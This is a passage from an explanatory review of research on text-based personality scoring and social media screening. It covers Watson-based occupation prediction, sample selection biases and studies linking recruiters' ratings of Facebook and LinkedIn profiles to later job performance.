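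### Job topics in the trait scores

Differences in trait scores between occupations most likely come from what people tweet about. IBM's 2017 model averages numerical representations of all the words a person has tweeted and computes every trait from that average. Words such as "code" and "plugin" shift a programmer's average, which can change the trait scores even if the programmer's personality is no different from a teacher's.

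The direction of the change depends on who used such words in the training data. In the Facebook study by Schwartz and colleagues, less extraverted people used "computer" more often. A model that had learned this association would lower the extraversion score of anyone who tweets about computers because of their job, including a very outgoing programmer. The Facebook users may have written about computers as a solitary hobby, while a programmer may only be discussing work.

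Each of the ten scores summarises the same words in a different way, so together they are ten measurements of a person's vocabulary. The classifier can use this information whatever the scores are called. For example, agreeableness scores can help distinguish chefs from software engineers even if the two groups are equally agreeable, as long as words about recipes and words about code affect the score differently.

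Hu and colleagues also ran their users' tweets through the Watson service. Software engineers scored lowest on extraversion and administrators highest. This broadly matches questionnaire results, which show software developers to be less outgoing than most people, so the Watson scores may contain some real trait information. But no correlation between a trait and a job type was stronger than .24 in either direction.

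The highest correlation, between neuroticism and being an office clerk, may be largely due to the clerks' age. Their tweets often contained "semester", "studying" and "homework", so many of them were probably students, and young people tend to score higher on neuroticism. A program that used this correlation to recommend jobs might suggest office work to anxious people just because anxious students often do it.

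### IBM's 12% average error

IBM's 2017 data can be used to check whether the 12% average error that Kern and colleagues cite is any better than giving everyone the average score. Arnoux and colleagues report how widely questionnaire scores varied among their 1,323 participants, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third column of the table estimates the error from giving everyone the average score, which is about 0.8 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve. The last column multiplies this by √(1 − r²) to estimate the error of a model with correlation r. Neither paper makes this comparison.

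| Trait | Standard deviation | Average error if everyone gets the mean | Expected average error of IBM's 2017 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .12 | .10 | .09 |
| Conscientiousness | .15 | .12 | .11 |
| Extraversion | .18 | .14 | .14 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | .10 | .10 |
| Neuroticism | .19 | .15 | .14 |
| Mean | .15 | .12 | .12 |

Before rounding, the two means are .123 and .116, so using a person's tweets reduces the average error by less than one point on a 100-point scale. This comparison assumes that IBM's 12% is on the same scale as the 2017 scores. The 12% figure is unlikely to refer to percentiles, the form in which the service reported its results. Giving everyone the 50th percentile would produce an average error of 25 points. To reduce that to 12, a model would need a correlation of roughly .85 with the questionnaire, but IBM's paper reports a correlation of .33.

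### From a present job to an ideal one

Kern and colleagues think their method could help in career guidance by sparing people a long questionnaire and suggesting occupations that traditional classifications would not group together. Someone whose job is being automated could use it to look for newer occupations with a similar profile. According to Online Gravity's *Jobs have personalities*, the researchers think the tool could help students narrow their options if used ethically. They note that the results may not apply beyond their sample of English-speaking Twitter users who state their occupation and write enough to be scored.

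The study's accuracy figure also doesn't measure how well a recommended job would suit someone. *Robot career advisor* presents the classifier as a system that could "recommend an occupation" suited to a person's traits with over 70% accuracy, but a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the job in the user's profile. Suggesting a job that would have suited the user better therefore counted as an error, and a classifier with 100% accuracy would recommend only the jobs people already had.

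Kiki Leutner, a business psychologist at University College London who was not involved in the research, told Nautilus that the data can show where extraverted people tend to work, but not whether they are better in those roles or whether people chose the right work. Margaret Kern, the lead author, told the magazine that she could easily imagine businesses using the method to screen employees and thought this would be "quite dangerous".

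The method could still be useful for career guidance even if the topic explanation is correct. People who write about software in their free time may well enjoy working with it, and interests that match a job predict performance better than general personality scores do. But the method learned each occupation's profile from people already in the job, whose tweets reflect their daily work. A school-leaver has no such tweets, and if she writes about homework and exams, the method may match her with teachers.

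### Fit, engagement and happiness in the same tweets

Some of the same researchers later tried to show that a good match benefits workers. In *Occupation-personality fit is associated with higher employee engagement and happiness*, McCarthy, Kern and colleagues (2022) used Australian Twitter accounts in 624 occupations and more detailed Watson scores, with 30 components of the Big Five. They built each occupation's profile from the 25 users who ranked highest in web searches for that job, because they thought these people were more representative and probably more successful. They used tennis players to check whether search rank was linked to success.

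For another 18,000 users, the researchers ranked all 624 occupations by how closely each occupation's profile matched the user's scores. They called a user whose actual job ranked first a "bullseye" and one whose job ranked last a "misfit". Users whose jobs ranked higher appeared happier and more engaged, and the researchers report that fit explained 25.7% of the variance in engagement.

That percentage describes group averages. The researchers calculated average happiness and median engagement for each group of people whose jobs had the same rank, then correlated these figures with the rank. With 18,000 people and 624 ranks, the groups averaged about 29 members. Combining 29 people's scores removes most of the variation between individuals, which makes a weak relationship look strong. If the groups are of similar size, a correlation of .5 at the group level corresponds to about .11 to .13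 between individuals. By that estimate, fit explains between 1% and 2% of the variation in engagement between individuals.

A further difficulty is that McCarthy and colleagues estimated happiness and engagement from the words in the same tweets that supplied the personality scores, without asking people about their work. A physiotherapist who tweets enthusiastically about physiotherapy will use words typical of prominent physiotherapists, and some of those words may also count as signs of engagement. The two scores could then rise together even if the physiotherapist hated the job and ran the account to attract patients. The researchers acknowledge that they measured engagement in general rather than at work, and warn that the happiness results may not be stable.

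Questionnaire research gives little reason to expect a large benefit from matching workers to jobs by their traits. The study of up to 30,883 German workers described earlier found no significant gain in well-being from an exact match between a worker's traits and the job's demands.

### Tests that would separate personality from topic

No independent replication of the 70% result appears to have been published. Behavioral Data Science's GitHub page lists the code for the map, and Kern and colleagues offered to share the Twitter data case by case. Recomputing the scores is harder because IBM was to shut down Watson Personality Insights completely by December 2021, according to *An Alternative to IBM Watson AI Personality Insights*, a page by its competitor Symanto. Researchers who want to score edited or newer tweets therefore need a different model.

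With such a model, researchers could remove job titles, technical terms and all tweets about work, then score the remaining text. If accuracy fell from 70% to 20%, job topics would explain most of the original result. If it hardly fell, that explanation would be less plausible, although subtler traces of work, such as when people tweet about their commute, could remain.

Researchers could run another control without editing the tweets, by replacing the ten trait and value scores with ten arbitrary summaries of the same tweets, each made by weighting the words at random. If these predicted occupation about as well, the trait scores' success would have nothing to do with personality. Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving questionnaires to a few thousand of the users and checking whether occupations that differ on the text-based scores also differ on the questionnaire.

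Old tweets from people who changed careers could show whether the scores reflect the person or the job. Suppose a teacher became a software engineer in 2018. If her tweets from 2015 already resembled a software engineer's, the scores may reflect something that drew her to the new work. If the resemblance appeared only after she changed jobs, the scores reflected her job.

Even a successful forecast of that kind would show only which jobs people enter, and people often enter jobs they dislike. To test whether recommendations based on tweets help people, a careers service could give them to a randomly chosen group of clients and give the rest its usual guidance. A few years later, it could compare how many in each group were still in their chosen occupation, how satisfied they were, and how well they did the work.

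## Whose posts the studies used and who is missing

A careers service could base recommendations on tweets only for clients who tweet, and most people rarely or never do. Kern and colleagues started with 1.5 million Twitter users and measured how accurately they could predict the occupations of 9,550 of them. The personality models also relied on unusual samples, made up largely of people in their teens and twenties who wrote a lot online and wanted to take a personality test. Results from such people may not hold for ordinary workers or job applicants.

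### From 1.5 million users to 9,550

The table follows the filters that Kern and colleagues applied.

| Step | Users left | Occupations left | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking Twitter users whose profile names a job | 1.5 million | 15,000 job titles searched | People without accounts, people who write in other languages, people who name no job |
| Enough text for IBM's Watson service | 128,279 | 3,513 | People who tweet little or nothing, people with private accounts |
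| Occupations with at least 50 users | 101,152 | 1,227 | People in rarer jobs |
| Ten common occupations, 955 users from each | 9,550 | 10 | Everyone in other jobs |

The text requirement excluded the most people, since only about 8.6% of the 1.5 million users had written enough. This is unsurprising because a small share of users write most tweets. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* examined the public accounts of 917 survey respondents over three months in 2021. The most active 25% of users produced 97% of the tweets, while the typical user in the other 75% posted nothing in a given month. About half of the active group's posts were retweets rather than their own words. At the group's median rate of 65 posts a month, an active user would need about six months to write 200 posts of their own.

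Leaving out private accounts excludes fewer people. In the Pew study, 89% of accounts were public, though many of their owners did not know this.

The requirement to name a job matters more for career guidance. Kern and colleagues suggest that their method could help new graduates and the unemployed, but people without a job have no current job title to put in their profiles. The ten occupations in the accuracy test are also a narrow selection, which includes superintendents, data scientists and athletics directors but no cleaners, drivers, shop assistants or care workers.

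### Who uses each platform now

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026. The table covers four of the platforms and shows the percentage of each group who said they ever use each one.

| US adults | Facebook | X (Twitter) | Reddit | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| Aged 18–29 | 69% | 31% | 40% | 41% |
| Aged 65 and over | 59% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
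| Men | 63% | 23% | 27% | 32% |
| Women | 77% | 14% | 23% | 30% |
| High school or less | 67% | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| College graduates | 70% | 22% | 36% | 51% |

Facebook's users come closest to a cross-section of the population. X has far fewer users, and more men than women use it. If a quarter of its users still write nearly all the posts, only about one American adult in twenty posts on it regularly.

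Posting may also be in decline. In Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 49% of British adults on social media said they actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024, though a change in survey method makes the size of the fall uncertain. Some people interviewed for the same research now prefer disappearing posts, which would leave less text for software to analyze.

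The people who post can change quickly even when a platform's audience changes slowly. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) used two large election surveys to estimate the party leanings of people who posted about politics on Twitter. In 2020, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points, after weighting people by how often they posted. By 2024, Republican voters had a small lead. Many Democrats still visited the site but posted much less. A profile of teachers or programmers built from 2019 tweets may therefore describe different people from those who post today.

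Personality may also influence which platform people choose. The World Economic Forum (2015) describes research in which people who preferred Facebook to Twitter scored higher on extraversion and neuroticism, while those who preferred Twitter liked mental effort more. The participants were mostly young women, so the pattern may not hold for other groups.

### Recruiting people for the training samples

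Arnoux and colleagues at IBM found their participants through advertisements on Twitter. People who clicked could answer a 15-minute questionnaire and see their own personality scores, provided they shared their tweets. In the main sample, limited to people with at least 200 tweets of their own, 70% were under 25 and 23% were under 18. Only 3%, or about 40 people, were over 54, so the researchers had very little evidence about how well the model works for someone considering a career change at 55.

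The myPersonality participants chose to take a personality quiz on Facebook and then donate their data. The 1,000 adults Peters and Matz drew from this group had an average age of 24, and 63% were women.

*PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers built the PANDORA dataset by searching Reddit for comments in which users reported their own Big Five test results. They found 1,608 such users, who had taken various online tests and described their scores in different formats, sometimes only in words such as "rock-bottom". The researchers converted all the scores to percentiles. They discarded results from services that infer personality from text, including Watson, because using them would have trained some of their models to reproduce another model's predictions.

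Reddit users who post their personality test results differ in personality from the general public. On average, they scored at the 37th percentile for extraversion, the 40th for conscientiousness and the 63rd for openness. Among the larger group who reported a Myers-Briggs type, nearly four in five were introverts. Of those with Big Five results whose gender was known, 61% were men, almost the reverse of the Facebook subsample. Gjurković and colleagues warn that their data certainly do not represent the general population and may not represent Reddit users either.

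### Biased averages

Selection can distort the average profile of an occupation even if the trait scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose that the more extraverted half of all accountants are twice as likely as the other half to tweet enough for a score. On a bell curve, the two halves average 0.8 standard deviations above and below the mean. The accountants in the sample would then have an average of

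(2/3 × 0.8) − (1/3 × 0.8) = 0.27

standard deviations above that of all accountants. A modest difference in who tweets could therefore create a gap at least as large as the typical ones in the Estonian questionnaire data.

### Biased accuracy

Selection can push an accuracy estimate in either direction. Requiring 200 posts raises it, because a model has more to read than it would for most users. A sample in which people have similar personalities lowers it, because there are fewer differences to detect. If the spread of a trait in the sample is u times its spread in the population, and text depends on the trait in the same way in both, a correlation of r in the population becomes

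ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

in the sample. With a spread 80% as large as the population's, a correlation of .35 falls to .29. An unusually varied sample has the opposite effect.

Selection probably made Kern and colleagues' occupation predictions look more accurate than they would be for workers in general. People who name their job in their profile are likely to tweet about it more than people who leave it out. The researchers could test the classifier only on people who named a job, because they did not know anyone else's.

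### Biased comparisons between occupations

If selection raised every occupation's extraversion score by the same 0.27 standard deviations, the differences between occupations would still be correct. But reasons for tweeting vary with the job. An agent may need a public account to find clients, while a nurse does not. If nearly all agents tweet but extraverted nurses are more likely to tweet than quiet ones, nurses in the sample will look more extraverted than agents even when the two occupations have the same average.

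Recruiting the groups in different ways adds to the problem. Karanatsiou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2020) trained a model on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small online tasks for pay. They then applied it to Twitter users in leadership positions and found that the leaders' trait scores clearly separated them from the recruits. This does not show that leaders have distinctive personalities, because people who do online tasks for pay may differ from other Twitter users, and leaders may use their accounts for work. Kern and colleagues' comparison of tennis professionals with people in other occupations has a similar weakness, because the tennis professionals came from world ranking lists.

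Two occupations can also look different because one has a larger share of women, especially if the software exaggerates the gap in agreeableness between women and men, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

### Promotional and staff-run accounts

A trait score describes the account's owner only if the owner wrote the posts. An agent or a sponsor's marketing department may write a tennis star's tweets, and the score may then reflect their writing rather than the player's. It is unclear how often this happens in research samples, since published studies rarely check who wrote the posts.

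Some researchers remove accounts that exist mainly for promotion. Karanatsiou and colleagues noticed that most tweets with five or more hashtags concerned contests or games. They excluded people who used Twitter only to enter giveaways or promote blogs, along with those who had private or inactive accounts. This reduced their sample from 243 to 229. Kern and colleagues report no comparable check in their methods section, even for the "manufacturer" accounts, some of which probably belong to companies. Checking 128,279 accounts by hand would take a long time, but they could have checked a random few hundred and reported how many belonged to individuals.

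### Posts written with AI

Nearly all the posts described so far date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. People can now have a chatbot write or edit their posts. Ofcom found that 54% of British adults, and 79% of those aged 16 to 24, use AI tools. It did not report what share of posts are written or edited with chatbots, and there seems to be no reliable estimate for personal accounts.

Software-written posts could make predictions less accurate. Suppose a model's scores correlate at .35 with questionnaire scores, and 30% of people then let software write all their posts. If those people's scores keep the same average and spread but no longer contain any information about them, the correlation across everyone falls to .70 × .35, or about .25. The real loss might be smaller because people still choose what to post about. Cues such as spelling, swearing and sentence length would lose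 the most predictive value.

AI writing could also introduce a systematic error. If chatbots make their users' posts polite and tidy, a model may overrate those users' agreeableness and conscientiousness. Younger people would then gain an advantage over older people who write their own posts.

### Tests on other kinds of text

Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 papers and concluded that text-based models do substantially worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on, though still better than chance.

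One of the harshest results comes from Akrami, Fernquist and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text*. Psychology students rated the personality shown in short texts from Swedish forums and news sites, and the researchers trained a language model to reproduce the ratings. They then applied the model to cover letters by 186 people who had completed a personality questionnaire, and to self-descriptions by 68 psychology students who had done the same. They measured accuracy as

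R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a program that gives everyone the average score, and negative for predictions worse than that. The model's mean R² across the five traits was .49 on forum texts held back from training, −1.34 on the cover letters and −2.44 on the self-descriptions.

The result is a reason for caution about applying a forum-trained model to job applications, but it does not show that the model ranked the letter writers no better than chance, because R² also penalises scores that are too high or too low overall. A model that ranked everyone perfectly but scored them all 1.5 standard deviations too high would have an R² of 1 − 1.5², or −1.25. The standard of comparison also changed, from students' ratings of a text to the writers' own questionnaire answers.

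The failure would not have been visible from average error alone. Average error was .84 points on the forum texts and .80 on the cover letters, but the letter writers' questionnaire scores varied much less than the students' ratings.

Results for other characteristics are more encouraging. In *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress using Social Media* (2018), some models trained on Facebook posts lost only 5% of their accuracy when they predicted stress from tweets, but those based on topics lost 50%, possibly because the groups of words that occur together on Facebook differ from those on Twitter. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022) compared Facebook posts with the same people's text messages and found that models transferred fairly well. Its outcomes included age, gender, depression and stress, so the result may not extend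 to the Big Five.

Some differences in accuracy between platforms come from the amount of text. Jaidka, Guntuku and Ungar (2018), in *Facebook versus Twitter*, found that models trained on Facebook posts predicted age, gender, stress and empathy better than models trained on tweets, but the advantage disappeared when both had the same amount of text. The same users still wrote more about family and emotions on Facebook, and more about their needs and ambitions on Twitter.

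### Languages, dialects and years

A model that weights English words cannot score Swedish posts. Akrami and colleagues had to collect and label their own texts because no large Swedish dataset existed. IBM's researchers expected their method to work in other cultures, but they had tested it only on English tweets. Large language models can process text in many languages. They were less accurate in the Italian Facebook study, but this may be due to the short questionnaire and smaller amount of text rather than the language.

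No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of Big Five predictions across dialects of one language. Researchers could test this by taking people with the same questionnaire scores and checking whether speakers of one dialect consistently get lower text-based scores. A high overall correlation would not rule out such a gap, particularly if few people in the sample speak that dialect.

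Direct tests across years are also scarce, although some cues are clearly out of date. In the Facebook posts that Schwartz and colleagues studied, "2day" and "ur" were signs of low openness. Many people used such spellings when typing on a phone keypad was slow. Someone who still writes "2day" may just be older, but a model trained on the old posts would still lower their openness score.

### Shrinking access to data

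Newer data would help answer these questions, but they have become harder to get. The myPersonality project stopped sharing its data with other researchers in 2018. Gjurković attributes the general shortage to privacy protection, regulation and the commercial interests of the platforms.

Researchers therefore keep returning to old collections. Novikov and colleagues found that almost 30 papers in their review used data from the same 250 Facebook users, a small part of myPersonality that had become public. *LEX-EC* (2026) tests language models on single status updates from myPersonality, which average 17 words, and on introductions from a student forum and the stream-of-consciousness essays by psychology students. *Personality Latents* (2026) uses the same essays, posts from a forum about Myers-Briggs types, and a copy of PANDORA without user names. Novikov and colleagues say the essays were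 written between 1997 and 2004, so most of their writers are now in their forties.

Reusing the same people's posts makes it easy to compare methods, but it doesn't test whether a method works on today's posts. Texts that have been public for years may also be in the training data of newer language models, which could make those models look more accurate than they are on unfamiliar writing.

### What larger samples can fix

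Larger samples reduce random error. Chance alone typically shifts the average trait score by about 0.14 standard deviations in a sample of 50 accountants, but by about 0.014 in a sample of 5,000. Larger samples also let researchers study rarer words and occupations, and test a model separately on groups such as people over 54, of whom IBM's sample had only about 40.

If extraverted accountants are more likely to tweet, however, the average is off by 0.27 standard deviations whether the sample has 50 accountants or 5,000. The larger sample only makes the wrong average look more certain. Adding accounts also doesn't correct for staff-written posts or outdated cues.

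Weighting can correct some imbalances in a sample, but it cannot make up for a group that is entirely absent. If a sample contains too few older women, researchers can count each of them more heavily. This works only if the older women in the sample resemble those outside it, and a woman who tweets every day may have little in common with one who has never opened an account.

A better study would start with a representative sample of workers and then ask for their accounts, as Pew did when it asked survey respondents for their Twitter handles. Researchers could give everyone the same personality questionnaire, record their jobs, and compare those who post with those who do not. They could then report how many workers have written enough to receive a score and how accurate the scores are.

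## Social media profiles as predictors of job performance

About two in three recruiters say they look at applicants' online profiles when deciding whom to hire (Mönke, Roulin and colleagues, 2024, *Validity of social media assessments in personnel selection*). Researchers call this practice cybervetting. The few researchers who followed job seekers into work found that recruiters' opinions of the job seekers' profiles had little or no relationship with their later job performance.

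Recruiters judged whole profiles, including photographs, friends' comments and lists of interests as well as posts, without using software. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about text-based trait scores, but they are the closest thing available to a test in real jobs.

### Facebook ratings and performance a year later

The most informative study is *Social Media for Selection?* by Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016). They recruited 416 students who were about to graduate from a university in the southeastern United States and look for work. With the students' permission, they took screenshots of each Facebook profile and showed them to 86 recruiters who had come to the university to hire. Without seeing résumés, each recruiter rated about five students on how suitable they seemed as applicants and on ten attributes such as dependability, intelligence and work ethic.

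About a year later, 292 of the students answered questions about their jobs, and supervisors rated the performance of 142. The table compares the recruiters' ratings with scores from tests and questionnaires the students had completed at the start.

| Measure at the start | Correlation with supervisor's overall rating | Correlation with intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's rating of suitability | −.07 | .00 |
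| Recruiter's ratings of ten attributes, averaged | −.12 | −.05 |
| Recruiter's ratings of attributes related to conscientiousness | −.18 | −.03 |
| College entrance test score | .20 | −.08 |
| Self-efficacy questionnaire (confidence in one's own abilities) | .27 | −.02 |
| Extraversion questionnaire | .22 | −.06 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | −.02 | −.10 |

Across three measures of performance, the correlations for suitability and the ten-attribute average ranged from −.13 to −.04, and none was statistically significant. The ratings also had no relationship with who quit, but only about 4% of the students had left their jobs, which is too few for a good test.

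Students who looked more conscientious (dependable and hard-working) on Facebook got slightly worse performance reviews from their supervisors, the opposite of what would be expected. The relationship was statistically significant, but it may be due to chance because the researchers tested many combinations of ratings and outcomes.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues also checked whether the Facebook ratings improved prediction beyond the tests, grades and questionnaires. Together, those measures explained 19% of the variance in overall performance. Adding the Facebook ratings raised this to 22%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The gain came mostly from a negative weight on the attribute ratings, so even if it were real, an employer could benefit from it only by preferring applicants whose profiles made a worse impression.

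The study can't rule out a weak positive relationship, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between suitability and overall performance runs from −.25 to .09. A sample of 142 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .23, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. The supervisors also rated generously, averaging 6.5 on what appears to be a seven-point scale, which left little variation to predict, although the test scores and some of the questionnaires did predict it.

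The recruiters might have made better predictions if they had been judging applicants for jobs they knew. They did not work for the organisations that later employed the students, and the students went into many kinds of work.

### Ratings of women, men and ethnic groups

Recruiters rated women as more suitable than men by 0.35 standard deviations, and White students as more suitable than Black and Hispanic students by about the same amount. The sample had only 29 Black and 45 Hispanic students, so the size of the ethnic gaps is uncertain. The ethnic groups hardly differed on the average of the ten attributes. An employer who relied on recruiters' overall impressions could therefore pass over more Black and Hispanic applicants without hiring better workers.

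Van Iddekinge and colleagues looked again at the 36 profiles with the lowest suitability ratings. They found swearing on 19 and photographs of parties or drinking on 17. Thirteen (36%) belonged to students who were clearly not White or whose names suggested they were not, compared with 22% of the whole sample.

### How little recruiters agree

For 90 of the students, a second recruiter also rated the profile. The reliability of the suitability ratings was .23, and that of the ten-attribute average was .14, so a student's ratings depended mostly on which recruiter read the profile.

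Disagreement of this kind limits how well any one recruiter can predict performance:

correlation for one recruiter = correlation for the shared impression × √reliability

The shared impression is the average opinion of a very large number of recruiters. If it correlated with performance at .30, and one recruiter's rating has a reliability of .23, that single rating would correlate with performance at .30 × √.23, or .14. An employer could get closer to .30 by averaging ten recruiters' ratings, but would lose most of the convenience of a quick look at Facebook. Averaging helps only if the shared impression is accurate, and the mostly negative correlations in this study are no evidence that it was.

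The recruiters' ratings of conscientiousness also correlated only .08 with the students' own questionnaire scores. Two earlier teams found average correlations of .31 and .20 between self-reports and judgements of personal websites, but they averaged the opinions of eleven and five student judges, and an applicant's profile rarely gets that many readers.

### What recruiters see and what sways them

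Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020), in *What's on job seekers' social media sites?*, examined the public Facebook pages of 266 American job seekers with an average age of 41. The table shows how many pages contained each kind of information.

| Information | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| Gender; race or ethnicity | 100% |
| Sexual orientation | 59% |
| Marital status | 58% |
| Education | 57% |
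| Swearing | 51% |
| Religion | 41% |
| Work experience | 41% |
| Alcohol use | 26% |
| Disability or major illness | 7% |
| Work-related training or skills | 5% |

A recruiter who opens one of these profiles is eight times as likely to learn the person's religion as any work-related training or skills. The profiles usually leave out the information that would help most with a hiring decision, and they make it hard to avoid seeing information that American employers generally aren't allowed to use.

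Zhang and colleagues then coded the profiles of 140 students from the earlier study and compared the contents with the recruiters' ratings. On a five-point scale, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for women than for men and 0.5 points higher for people in a relationship than for single people. Students whose profiles showed their religious beliefs received ratings about 0.4 points lower than those of other students. Profiles that showed education, job skills and good writing tended to get higher ratings, while those that showed swearing, drug use, sexual content and violence tended to get lower ones. Volunteering and other extracurricular activities made no detectable difference.

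There is little evidence that people who post about drugs cause trouble at work, though recruiters may reasonably suspect it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 146 undergraduates in which Becton and colleagues found no relationship between Facebook content showing swearing or substance use and self-reported misconduct at work. People may hide misconduct when asked about it, so supervisors' records would be a better test.

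An experiment confirms that social media profiles can affect hiring decisions. Türker and Üngüren (2025), in *Digital footprints and recruitment*, gave 480 managers and personnel specialists at Turkish hotels the résumés of fictional candidates. Some also saw a professional-looking social media profile, and others saw an unprofessional one. The unprofessional profile made evaluators less willing to hire even highly qualified candidates. The experiment measured willingness to hire rather than job performance, so it can't show whether the evaluators' reluctance was justified.

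### Training recruiters to rate profiles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether rules like those of structured interviews would help recruiters judge Facebook profiles. They showed 60 new recruiters the profiles of 81 students, chosen at random from the 140.

Eighteen of the recruiters gave each student a single rating, using whatever method they liked. The other 42 first took a 20-minute course on how to focus on work-related information, take notes and avoid common biases. They then spent 15 minutes on each profile and rated five characteristics, including integrity and stress tolerance, on scales with examples of low, moderate and high levels. Two of these recruiters rated each student independently, and the researchers averaged their scores.

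| Outcome | Correlation with unstructured ratings | Correlation with structured ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Performing assigned duties | .07 | −.06 |
| Helping beyond assigned duties | −.01 | −.22 |
| Intention to quit | .12 | .02 |

The structured ratings did no better, and students with higher ratings were, if anything, less helpful at work. The trained recruiters also didn't agree much with one another. The reliability was .30 for a single recruiter's rating and .46 for the average of two. Recruiters mostly gave a student similar scores on all five characteristics, which suggests that they were still recording a general impression.

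With 81 people, the correlation of .07 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.15 to .28. This is also not an independent replication, because the students and their job outcomes came from Van Iddekinge's original study. Zhang and colleagues date those outcomes to 6 to 12 months after first contact. If those students or supervisors were unusual, that would affect the results of both papers.

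Structuring social media assessments differently might still help, and Hartwell, Levashina and Campion propose nine ways to do so, adapted from research on interviews. But unlike an interviewer, a recruiter reading Facebook profiles can't ask every applicant how they handled a difficult customer and has to work with whatever each person happened to post.

### The earlier, more hopeful results

*Future employment selection methods* (Kluemper and Rosen, 2009) reported that judges who saw only social networking profiles could usually tell high performers from low ones. In 2012, Kluemper, Rosen and Mossholder published two larger studies with more than 500 students, according to *Researchers discover links between Facebook profiles, personality and job success* (Goodson, 2012). Evaluators with modest training spent a few minutes on each Facebook profile and rated the student's personality. The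 trade publication ERE reported that these ratings correlated with academic and job performance, generally more strongly than the students' own questionnaire answers did.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues point out that only 56 of the 500 students had job performance ratings from a supervisor. Ratings of emotional stability and agreeableness correlated significantly with performance, but ratings of the other three traits, including conscientiousness, did not. In a sample of 56, a correlation has to reach about .26 to be significant, so the significant correlations are likely to be overestimates.

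Mönke and Schäpers, in *Too early to call*, defend the 2012 result. They note that its correlations are similar to those researchers expect from ordinary personality questionnaires, and they argue that the contradictory findings leave the question open. That is fair for small correlations, but the larger study by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, with working recruiters and actual job seekers, gives little support to the idea that a recruiter's impression of a Facebook profile strongly predicts job performance.

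### LinkedIn profiles

LinkedIn profiles could predict job performance better than Facebook profiles because people use LinkedIn to describe their work. The commentary *Cybervetting: Facebook is Dead, Long Live LinkedIn?* (2022) argues that only information about work behaviour should help predict work outcomes, since someone may be outgoing with friends but reserved at work.

Nicolas Roulin and Julia Levashina tested LinkedIn profiles as a hiring tool in *LinkedIn as a new selection method* (2019). Their raters reached acceptable agreement about applicants' skills, personality and cognitive ability, and ratings made a year apart were correlated. People whose profiles earned better hiring recommendations were also more likely to get a job in line with their degree or a promotion. But getting a job doesn't show that someone performs well in it. If other employers saw the same profiles and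 liked the same things, the recommendations would predict who got hired even if they were unrelated to performance.

Aguado, Andrés and colleagues (2019) counted features of the LinkedIn profiles of 615 employees at a Spanish technology company, such as contacts, past jobs and groups followed, and compared them with company records of the employees' work. Among the 502 junior employees, those who were more active and better connected on LinkedIn spent a larger share of their hours on productive work (r = .27 after a small correction) and had less unexplained absence (−.17). None of the features predicted supervisors' overall assessments, although those assessments were unreliable.

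Everyone in the Spanish study already worked for the company, so the direction of the relationship is unclear. Employees with plenty of client work may gain more contacts through it. The researchers counted contacts and jobs but didn't score the writing, so their results don't show that the language of a profile reveals anything useful.

Two commentaries from 2022 differ in how they describe a study by Cubrich and colleagues, which compared features of employees' LinkedIn profiles with their sales results. *Cybervetting* reports that employees whose profiles had a summary section and a company logo in the background sold more. Mönke and Schäpers list the study among those that found almost no relationship with performance. Both descriptions could be accurate if only a few features correlated with sales, but those correlations may then be due to chance.

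The 2024 review by Mönke and colleagues covers both kinds of platform. They found 12 studies, in which 536 people rated the profiles of 2,019 others. The reliability of a single rater was mostly poor. The ratings showed adequate agreement with other measures of personality, which tended to be higher for extraversion and lower for neuroticism. Their correlations with job-related outcomes were small or close to zero. Profiles can therefore give a fair impression of some traits but still be of little use for predicting performance.

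### The missing study of text-based scores

Software avoids some of the recruiters' problems. It gives the same text the same score if its settings don't change, and it doesn't process the profile photographs unless someone supplies them. Poor results for human readers therefore don't prove that software would fail.

No published study appears to have computed trait scores from job seekers' posts and compared them with supervisors' ratings of their later work. The closest is a doctoral dissertation, *Social Media, Personality, and Leadership as Predictors of Job Performance* (Lisk, 2020), which reports that social media can improve predictions for entry-level jobs when employers combine it with other selection methods. It recommends automated screening over individual human ratings to reduce bias. Other researchers would need to repeat the result with trait scores from text before an employer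 could rely on it.

### Multiplying the correlations

Without such a study, the expected accuracy has to come from multiplying two correlations: about .30 between text-based scores and a trait, and about .20 between conscientiousness and performance. If posts are related to performance only through the trait, the result is

.30 × .20 = .06

The correlations multiply because the text-based score and performance are related only through the trait. Measured in standard deviations from the average, a person's score is .30 times their trait level plus an unrelated remainder, and their performance is .20 times their trait level plus another unrelated remainder. The correlation is the average product of the score and performance. The terms containing remainders average to zero, which leaves .30 × .20 times the average squared trait level. That average is 1, so the correlation is .30 × .20.

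At a correlation of .06, an applicant in the top third on the text-based score has about a 36% chance of being in the top third for performance, compared with 33% for an applicant chosen at random. Researchers would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship this weak, which is more people than were rated in the 12 studies in the 2024 review combined.

Using all five traits hardly changes the result. The best combination of the five text-based scores would correlate with performance at about .08 if each score correlates at .30 with its own trait, the traits are uncorrelated, and the traits predict performance as well as Sackett and colleagues estimate.

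The figure of .06 is too low if posts contain useful information that the trait leaves out. A technical writer's posts may show how well she explains things, and a programmer's may show what he knows about databases. The full formula adds a term for this:

correlation = .30 × .20 + p × √(1 − .30²) × √(1 − .20²)

Here p is the correlation between the text-based score and performance among people with the same level of the trait.

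| Correlation among people with the same trait level (p) | Correlation across all applicants |
|---|---|
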